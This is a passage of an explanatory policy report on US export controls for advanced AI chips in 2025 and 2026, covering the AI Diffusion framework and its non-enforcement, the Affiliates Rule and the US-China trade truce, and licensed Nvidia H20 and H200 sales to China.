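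BIS set the middle group's limits in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the small-order limit of 26,900,000 comes to about 1,700 H100s and the country allocation of 790,000,000 to about 50,000.

| Way to buy | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26,900,000 per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790,000,000 per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
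| National validated end user | 633,000,000 per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | A share of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company |

To use the small-order exception, an exporter had to sell directly to the buyer instead of through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that its purchases from all sellers that year were within the limit. For larger orders, BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its allocation, and then refuse them. A government that gave security assurances could get its allocation doubled. Because the limits counted computing power, newer chips would use them up faster, and a country's standard allocation would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

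The country allocation was much less restrictive than it looked because chips for validated data centers did not count toward it, as BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Several companies could each hold a separate national allocation in the same country. BIS set those allocations to trail the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need by about a year.

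Universal status was for companies from the partner countries, including the big American cloud providers. They could build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in the middle group and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A US company with a million H100s could therefore put up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in India.

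### Security conditions and model weights

Validated data centers had to meet the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, with an outside audit every year. BIS also required server rooms without windows, background checks on staff, tracked shipments and a count of chips twice a year. Companies had to show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips.

An applicant for national status had to explain how it would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips replied to nearby secure servers. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometers from the server.

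The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers set during an AI model's training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS created a code, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and required a license to send them to any country. BIS would normally refuse licenses for companies based outside the partner group. An American developer could still store weights in a secure data center in Brazil run by a partner-country company, and customers could use the model over a network.

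BIS exempted models with published weights, and any closed model less capable than the best published one. The control would therefore cover fewer models as open ones improved. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips.

The chip limits alone would not have prevented such training in the middle group. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, 50,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But a country would have had to put its entire licensed allocation into one cluster, and the rules barred validated companies from training a 4E091 model outside the partner countries without permission.

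### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued that earlier controls dealt with small numbers of chips going to dangerous places, but not with very large numbers going anywhere else. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide requirement would let officials see where large clusters were going before the chips left, and demand security measures in return for a license. BIS also wanted the most advanced AI development to stay in the United States and partner countries.

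That second aim explains much of the opposition. The risk of smuggling might justify close scrutiny of a data center in Malaysia, but it does little to justify limiting chip exports to Poland or Switzerland. The European Commission said that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. The rule also split the EU's single market, since German companies could buy chips freely but Polish companies could not.

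Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, described it as one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry. Oracle had recently announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security standards but asked the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits, which he said would push countries in the middle group toward Chinese suppliers.

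China probably could not have supplied those countries, at least in 2025. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, nearly all for Chinese customers. The argument was stronger over a longer period, because a country that expects a limit in 2027 has a reason to look for other suppliers before then.

Although others in the industry opposed the framework, the AI developer Anthropic supported it. Anthropic also asked BIS to lower the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s, which it thought smugglers could exploit.

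### The decision not to enforce it

In early May 2025, a Commerce Department spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Mintz's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Chip Controls* (2025). On May 13, two days before exporters had to comply, the department said it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department promised a formal repeal and a replacement, and argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

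President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to a Saudi company. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the United Arab Emirates to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Both countries had needed licenses since 2023, so the government could still negotiate terms with each of them, but it had no such leverage over Malaysia or Singapore.

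### Guidance on Ascend chips and diversion

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, including one on AI training for Chinese customers. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, saw them as taking a "narrower aim" at China's access to chips.

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item subject to the EAR that they know is connected to a violation. In *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS said it would presume that this prohibition applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned that it probably applied to any Chinese-designed chip at the 3A090 level.

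BIS reasoned that producing such a chip probably required US licenses at several stages, including one for the designer to send the design to a foundry and one for the foundry to send the finished chip back. Huawei's involvement could itself trigger a license requirement because of the footnote to its Entity List entry. If nobody had obtained these licenses, the chip was the product of a violation. BIS told buyers to ask their suppliers for proof of authorization, but exempted anyone who obtained a chip only to test its capabilities.

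BIS at first said in its press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but soon softened this to a warning about the risks. China's commerce ministry responded that companies helping to carry out the US measures could be breaking Chinese law. The guidance could deter a bank or data center outside China that depends on American suppliers, but the United States has few ways to enforce it against users inside China.

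The other document, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), listed warning signs for sellers, such as a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or a data center that could not show it had enough power and cooling to run the chips it ordered. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion* summarized the schemes BIS was targeting as transshipment, disguised buyers and misuse of data centers. The guidance imposed no new license requirement, but a seller that ignored a listed warning sign would find it harder to argue that it had not known where the chips were going.

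### Which rules were still in force

A press release cannot change the text of a regulation, so the framework stayed in the EAR. This caused confusion because BIS had used the framework to rewrite older controls as well as add new ones.

The most important example was the headquarters test of 2023, which requires a license for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explained that, for the most powerful chips, the framework moved this requirement from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6 and merged it into the new worldwide requirement. The text that required a license to send H100s to a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore was now part of the rule that BIS had said it would not enforce. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that exporters had asked BIS whether the old requirement survived. BIS did not confirm that it had until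 its May 2026 guidance.

By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on whether agencies have followed the Congressional Review Act, had questioned the legality of the announcement. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether this applied to the press release. The Commerce Department argued that it had only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO disagreed. It accepted that an agency may set priorities among cases, but found that refusing to apply a rule to anyone changed companies' rights and obligations. The department had told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

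GAO cannot force an agency to comply, and Congress could overturn the policy only with the president's signature or by overriding a veto. The decision still mattered to exporters because GAO said the framework remained legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their sales against the framework, since the government has five years to bring a case. Prosecuting a company that had relied on an official announcement would be difficult, but a cautious exporter could not rule it out.

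BIS could have avoided most of this by quickly publishing a short repeal that restored the older text, without taking comments first. A year after the announcement, it had still not published one.

### The replacement that BIS withdrew

In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the government said that BIS would repeal "portions" of the framework and write a "more streamlined" one, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule restricting shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. The department does not appear to have issued that rule, but Malaysia soon began requiring its own permits for exports of American AI chips.

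On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. The draft would have required US approval for chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), even though the administration had denounced the January 2025 framework as burdensome. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that officials considered requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. BIS withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. A US official told Freifeld that the proposal "was always a draft and remains a draft".

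### Licensing the world or targeting China

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders 5,000 H100s for a hidden Chinese buyer. Under the 2023 rule, the exporter needs a license only if it knows, or should know, about that buyer, so the government usually has to detect the fraud after the chips have shipped. Under the framework, the company would have needed a license first, and officials with access to intelligence could have examined the order. Experience from the late 1990s suggests that this helps. When exporters had to give advance notice of computer sales, officials objected to about one in nine. But the company could have split the order among four apparently unrelated firms, each using a false certificate to claim the small-order exception.

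Worldwide licensing also burdens many honest buyers to catch a few dishonest ones. BIS estimated that the framework would add only 800 filings, which seems low for a rule covering more than 100 countries. A rule limited to particular countries is less burdensome and causes fewer disputes with allies, but smugglers can move to a country it doesn't cover. The Entity List is narrower still and works only once officials know who the buyer is.

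A worldwide requirement also gives the United States something to bargain with. Biden's officials wanted security commitments in exchange for chips, and Trump's considered asking for investment as well. The chance to bargain is a reason to keep control over sales even where the risk of diversion is small, so foreign buyers have grounds to doubt that the requirement is only about security.

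## Presidential reviews and the ownership rule, 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered a general search for gaps in US export controls on January 20, 2025, almost four months before his Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion framework. The search produced a secret report. The White House's AI plan offered a longer list of ideas that July. But the broadest new control of 2025 depended on who owned the buyer, and it became part of a trade negotiation with China within weeks.

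### How a president orders a review

The president orders a review in a memorandum that sets out the question and names the officials responsible. The departments send back recommendations, the White House chooses which to adopt, and BIS drafts a rule for other departments to review.

Presidential reviews can also loosen export controls. A review that President Obama ordered in 2009 led the government to move thousands of less sensitive military parts from State Department licensing to the more flexible Commerce Department system.

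*America First Trade Policy* (White House, 2025), a memorandum from Trump, was mostly about tariffs and trade deficits. In one paragraph, he directed the secretaries of state and commerce to review the export control system with other agencies involved in it. They had to recommend how to preserve America's technological lead and how to "identify and eliminate loopholes in existing export controls", especially those that let strategic rivals or their proxies obtain goods, software, services or technology. Services would include rented computing time. Trump also asked for advice on enforcement, including trade measures to encourage foreign countries to comply.

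The commerce secretary had 71 days, until April 1, to combine this review with eight others, on subjects ranging from steel tariffs to fentanyl, in a single report. The memorandum did not change any license requirements.

The departments delivered their report on time, but the White House kept the full text secret. The public summary, the White House's *Report to the President on the America First Trade Policy* (2025), has two sentences on export controls. The first states that advanced American technology must not reach adversaries. The second calls for controls that are "simpler, stricter, and more effective" while promoting American dominance in AI. Other chapters are more specific, including details such as Turkey's 60.3 percent tariff on apples. McLarty's *America First Trade Policy Recommendations* (2025), a consulting firm's note to clients, called the export control recommendations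 vague and said they made it hard to tell what the administration would do first.

Buyers would use a published list of loopholes, which is a good reason to keep it secret. But the secrecy makes it impossible to say which later rules came out of the review. BIS has since written rules against two gaps of the kind Trump described, unlisted subsidiaries and remote access, though either rule could have had other origins.

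### The AI Action Plan

The White House was more open in July 2025, when it released a 28-page AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in his first week. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, contains four groups of recommendations for tightening controls.

The most technical one concerned chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies controlled complete machines but did not control many of the subsystems inside them, so the White House wanted the Commerce Department to write new controls on subsystems. A Chinese toolmaker that cannot buy an etching machine may still be able to buy the pumps, valves and power supplies to build one. BIS already required a license for some parts if the seller knew they were going to a Chinese toolmaker, but that control covers only parts with their own code on the control list. A new list of subsystems would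 add codes and make it harder for sellers to claim ignorance. The list would do little unless allies adopted similar controls, because Japanese and European companies make many of the same parts.

The White House also wanted officials to explore location verification, in which a chip provides evidence of where it is. A bipartisan group of lawmakers was already trying to require it. Some technology policy experts objected that a mandate would be hard to carry out and could push foreign buyers toward chips without the feature, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement*.

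A third recommendation was that the Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers were diverting chips, and then check more buyers there. BIS had no export control officer in most countries, and the White House singled out those countries.

The last group was about allies. The White House wanted them to adopt American controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies could not. If allies did backfill, it wanted the United States to consider using the foreign direct product rule or "secondary tariffs", which would punish a country for its trade with China.

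The plan had no more legal force than the January memorandum, and it created no new license requirements when it was released in July 2025. The table shows what had happened to the recommendations by early December 2026.

| Recommendation | Outcome | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate loopholes (January memorandum) | Affiliates Rule of September 2025, now suspended; remote access rule of November 2026, in force | Rules |
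| Control equipment subsystems | No dedicated BIS rule appears to have followed | None |
| Explore location verification | Lawmakers proposed a mandate; BIS does not appear to have issued one | Bill |
| Monitor buyers in high-risk countries | License requirement for chips to five more countries in November 2026 | Rule, but a different remedy |
| Press allies to match US controls | The Match Act, a 2026 bill | Bill |

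In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. Licensing lets officials examine an order before the chips leave. The White House had recommended more monitoring after chips arrive, which depends more on staff and money than on rules.

BIS named a draft rule after the plan but withdrew the draft in March 2026. It was the closest BIS came to a general follow-up, though it included worldwide licensing, which the plan had not recommended.

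The plan also urged the government to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. Trump signed an executive order creating a program for this the day the plan came out. The government acted much more slowly on the recommendations to restrict sales, probably because each would cost an American company or an ally some business.

### From separate companies to shared ownership

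The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register the next day. It dealt with one of the oldest gaps in the Entity List.

Until then, BIS had asked whether a company was "legally distinct" from the listed one. A branch office was part of the listed company, so exporters needed a license to sell to it even if it used another name. A separately registered subsidiary was a different company, and exporters could sell to it freely unless BIS had listed it too. To restrict sales to subsidiaries, BIS had to name each one, as it had done with Huawei's.

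A listed company could register a new firm in days, faster than BIS could list it. BIS had to find the firm, gather evidence against it, get a majority vote from a committee of several departments and publish a notice. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS acknowledged that it had often published extra rules just to keep up.

Under the new rule, any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more faces the same restrictions as its owners. BIS took this ownership test from the Treasury Department, which had long used it for financial sanctions. BIS also applied the test to subsidiaries of companies on a separate list of military buyers, and to subsidiaries of some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

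BIS illustrated the calculation with two listed owners. Company A needs a license for everything subject to the EAR, and officials presume denial. Company B needs one only for goods on the control list, and officials decide case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C. C is subject to A's terms because they are stricter, and it would be even if the two stakes were swapped.

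If C owns half of Company D, D is also covered. The listed companies' economic interest in D is only 25 percent (half of their 50 percent interest in C), but once C is covered, it counts as a listed owner of the next company down. The rule therefore does not multiply the percentages along a chain.

The table adds two more companies to show where the rule stops. A owns 49 percent of X, and X owns all of Y.

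| Company | Owners | Listed companies' economic share | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15%, others 50% | 50% | Yes, on A's terms |
| D | C 50%, others 50% | 25% | Yes, on A's terms |
| X | A 49%, others 51% | 49% | No |
| Y | X 100% | 49% | No |

The listed companies have almost twice as large a share of Y as of D, but the rule covers only D. A listed company can therefore avoid the rule by selling a small stake in its subsidiary to a friendly investor, much as Nvidia avoided earlier rules by turning off part of a chip. BIS anticipated this and told exporters to treat a significant minority stake, or shared directors, as a warning sign that calls for more investigation. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent.

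The footnotes on the Entity List pass from owners to the companies they own in the same way. If Huawei owned 15 percent of a joint venture and another listed company owned 35 percent, the direct product rule for Huawei would apply to the venture. A Taiwanese foundry could then need a license to sell it even ordinary chips.

### What the rule asked of exporters

Under the old practice, an exporter simply searched the government's screening list for the customer's name and sold if there was no match. The Affiliates Rule required the exporter to find out who owned the customer, who owned those owners, and so on. A mistake could bring a penalty even if the exporter had acted in good faith. If the exporter knew that a listed company held a stake but could not learn how large it was, it had to settle the question, apply for a license or find an exception before shipping.

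BIS argued that companies already did this work to comply with Treasury sanctions, which is true of banks and large exporters but less so of a small supplier of laboratory equipment. BIS expected only 245 more license applications a year, but that figure leaves out the main costs, which were researching owners and giving up sales to customers whose owners were unclear.

The rule also made restrictions on subsidiaries automatic, whereas officials had previously needed a majority vote to restrict one. A subsidiary that wanted an exemption now needed a unanimous vote to change its owner's entry. A temporary license allowed some sales to continue until November 28.

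The Affiliates Rule changed less for advanced AI chips than it seemed to, because the 2023 headquarters test already covered sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, whether or not BIS had listed the parent. The rule mattered more for chipmaking equipment, software, parts and ordinary chips, which a listed company's subsidiary could often still buy before it took effect.

Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, was the best-known case. BIS had listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, and the new rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. On September 30 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company, citing poor management rather than the American rule. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and some carmakers soon had to cut production.

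### China's response and the truce

China began requiring licenses to export several rare earths in April 2025, in response to American tariffs. Manufacturers use these metals in magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. On October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced much wider controls. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that they also covered some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

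The new Chinese rules resembled American ones. A de minimis rule would require companies in other countries to get China's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. China would also normally refuse exports to companies at least half owned by parties on its control lists. China's commerce ministry complained that the American ownership rule had affected thousands of Chinese companies. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and export controls on critical software.

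Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute for a year when they met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States lowered some tariffs. China agreed to buy soybeans, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and pause the October controls (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). China kept the April licensing requirement. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from November 10, 42 days after it took effect.

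Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), the ownership test would automatically return to the regulations on November 10, 2026, unless BIS acted again. Until then, BIS would go back to listing subsidiaries one by one.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and announced that the truce would last until January 10, 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent wanted time to explore a "bigger deal" and complained that China was behind on some of its farm purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which took effect on November 9, the last day of the original suspension.

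China extended its side of the bargain the same day, prolonging the pause on the October controls and, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported, the pause on its restrictions against 16 American companies and organizations. Two weeks later it extended the pause on its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a ban it had imposed in response to the American equipment rule of December 2024.

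| Measure | In force from | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's wider controls on rare earths and other goods | Announced October 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's restrictions on 16 US companies and organizations | April 2025 | About January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | January 27, 2027 |

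### Security rule or bargaining chip

Critics of the suspension can cite BIS's own words. In September 2025, BIS wrote that national security required the Affiliates Rule "or a Stricter Rule". Six weeks later, it suspended the rule without finding that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries to evade controls. Neither suspension notice mentions China or the truce. Both times, BIS also said it would wait until later rulemaking to consider the public comments on the rule.

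The suspension also has practical drawbacks. Listed companies have had more than a year to buy through existing subsidiaries, set up new ones and reduce their stakes to 49 percent. The suspension also gives China a reason to retaliate against the next control. Chinese commentators object to the bargaining too, but for the opposite reason. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reported that Chinese experts wanted Washington to stop creating new restrictions to use as leverage.

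The case for the truce is that the United States depends heavily on Chinese minerals. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Even under the narrower April controls, Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it could not get enough magnets. American weapons makers need the same materials, so a long cutoff could have harmed US security more than the subsidiary gap did. BIS could also still list any subsidiary it was worried about, and AI chips sold to Chinese subsidiaries still required a license.

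On balance, the mineral argument justified suspending the rule in November 2025, because the United States had no other supplier large enough. But if supplies were that fragile, the United States should have secured them before issuing the rule. The two governments mostly returned to where they had been before September 29, except that China had now shown it could get an American security rule suspended. New mines and refineries take years to build, so a 14-month truce provides only a small part of the time the United States needs.

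Events since then do not support the broader claim that every chip control can now be traded away in negotiations. BIS released the remote access rule on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips unresolved. Yet on November 24 China extended the suspension of its mineral ban, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). China chose an end date 17 days after the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends, so it will know whether that rule has come back before it has to decide whether to reinstate the ban on gallium.

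## Licensed chip sales to China, from the H20 to the H200

The government can also reopen a trade by granting licenses it used to refuse, without suspending any rule. In 2025 and 2026 it did this for two Nvidia chips, first the H20 and then the much more powerful H200. The thresholds that define a controlled chip did not change.

### The H20 letter and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just below the 2023 thresholds, so it had not previously needed a license. BIS imposed the requirement through another "is informed" letter rather than by changing the thresholds. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips, neither of which the 2023 formulas measured. According to Nvidia, the government was concerned that the chips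 would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and parts it could no longer use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and said it missed another $2.5 billion in sales afterward. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its chip for China, the MI308.

The halt lasted three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States was offering China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also tied the decision to talks with Beijing over rare earth magnets.

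The government issued the licenses in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

### Can the government charge for a license?

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported goods because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the port services the exporter used. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on value. The government's best answer was that the companies had agreed to pay, so the payment was not a tax. But the companies could not make the sales without a license, so their agreement looks less than voluntary.

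The Export Control Reform Act is a second obstacle because it bars any fee in connection with a license application. Officials could argue that a share of later sales is not a fee for handling an application. That argument would be weak if they had granted the licenses in return for a promise of that share.

No court appears to have ruled on either question. The companies wanted to sell, so they had little reason to sue. An outside critic would have had trouble showing the direct injury that federal courts require. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that officials expected at least 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it.

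The payment also drew a policy objection. The act allows controls only as far as security or foreign policy requires. A payment doesn't make a dangerous sale safer, and it is hard to see why a harmless sale needs a license.

The deal raised little money because Beijing discouraged purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials also pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

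On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. This time the government collected the fee as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China would not normally pass through the United States. The new arrangement required them to enter the country so that the government could charge the tariff, as Technopolis News explained in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

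The tariff was legally safer than a share of export revenue because import duties are constitutional. A court might still look at how the tariff works in practice. It falls mainly on chips about to leave the country, because Trump exempted chips for American data centers and most other domestic uses.

### The two limits of January 2026

On January 15, 2026, BIS issued a rule that moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (GB/s). The bandwidth limit excludes chips that have modest processing power but would run trained models well because their memory is very fast.

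The H200 and MI325X figures in the table below come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and the B200 figures come from Nvidia. The TPP column uses each chip's 16-bit rate.

| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (must be below 6,500) | Review of a direct sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| MI325X | 1,300 × 16 = 20,800 | 6,000 | Case by case |
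| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

BIS evidently set the first limit to fit the MI325X, which is 1 percent below it. Both eligible chips far exceed the licensing threshold of 4,800. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, whose sales to China the government had stopped nine months earlier.

### The conditions

An applicant who wants case-by-case review has to certify several things, and BIS presumes denial if the certifications are missing.

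Under the first condition, a company's total exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If American customers have received a million H200s, Nvidia can send China up to 500,000. The condition also prevents Nvidia from using this route for another China-only chip like the H20, because a chip with no American sales has a quota of zero.

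The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that making chips for China will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. The second condition is hard to verify unless the chips come from existing stock. The H200 and the newer B200 are made with closely related TSMC processes, so almost any new production of one could in theory displace the other.

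Before each shipment leaves, a laboratory headquartered in the United States and with no stake in the deal must test a sample of the chips there. It checks processing power, memory and connection speeds against the license application. The test would catch a chip more powerful than the exporter had declared, but it can't reveal where the chip will go.

That depends on checking the customer. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens clients, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not use the chips, even over a network. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. These conditions are sensible, but BIS has to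 enforce them inside Chinese data centers, where its inspectors have always needed Beijing's cooperation.

### Why sales outside China stayed closed

Without giving a reason, BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips if they were shipped to China from another country or sold to a Chinese-owned company outside China.

Shipments from abroad are excluded, probably because the laboratory test and the tariff both require the chip to enter the United States. An H200 sent directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen would avoid both.

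The exclusion of Chinese subsidiaries abroad is harder to explain. One possible reason is that the quota counts only chips sent to China and Macau, so a Chinese company could otherwise build a huge data center in Malaysia without using any of the quota. BIS could have prevented this by counting chips sent to subsidiaries abroad as well. The exclusion also steers Chinese buyers toward data centers in China, which American officials find harder to inspect than those in a country like Japan.

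### Approvals and deliveries

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license records from December 2025 through May 2026 that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), BIS received requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approved more than 879,000.

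The approvals for China came to more than 17 times the processing power of the basic allocation that a country such as Poland or India would have received under the AI Diffusion framework. That allocation was equal to about 50,000 H100s for three years.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The law allowed the approvals because the Pentagon's list is separate from the EAR's definition of a military user. The Commerce Department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.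 But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By mid-August Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and a few other companies later got similar amounts.

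Beijing was the main obstacle. It approved imports case by case and required companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The American licenses, however, only allowed the chips to be used in China. Hong Kong was the obvious place to satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but the EAR treat it as part of China. But Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage there. They draw up to 700 watts each, so running them all would take up to about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

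Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the reported number of chips is too high. The tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would be about $600 million if customs officials valued them at their sale price.

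On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments and had included none in its forecast. She gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before and returned the week after. The government did not withdraw its policy. Days after Kress spoke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

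The US government deliberately opened the H200 route, which Technopolis News called a loophole. BIS could close it again with another rule that takes effect the day it is published. Because BIS can change the policy by rule, some members of Congress want a statutory bar on stronger chips.

### The arguments over selling

Supporters of the sales argue first that American chipmakers can spend the revenue on research. This argument has been weak so far, because licensed sales to China made up 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, which was $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier. China could become a much bigger customer if Beijing allowed it.

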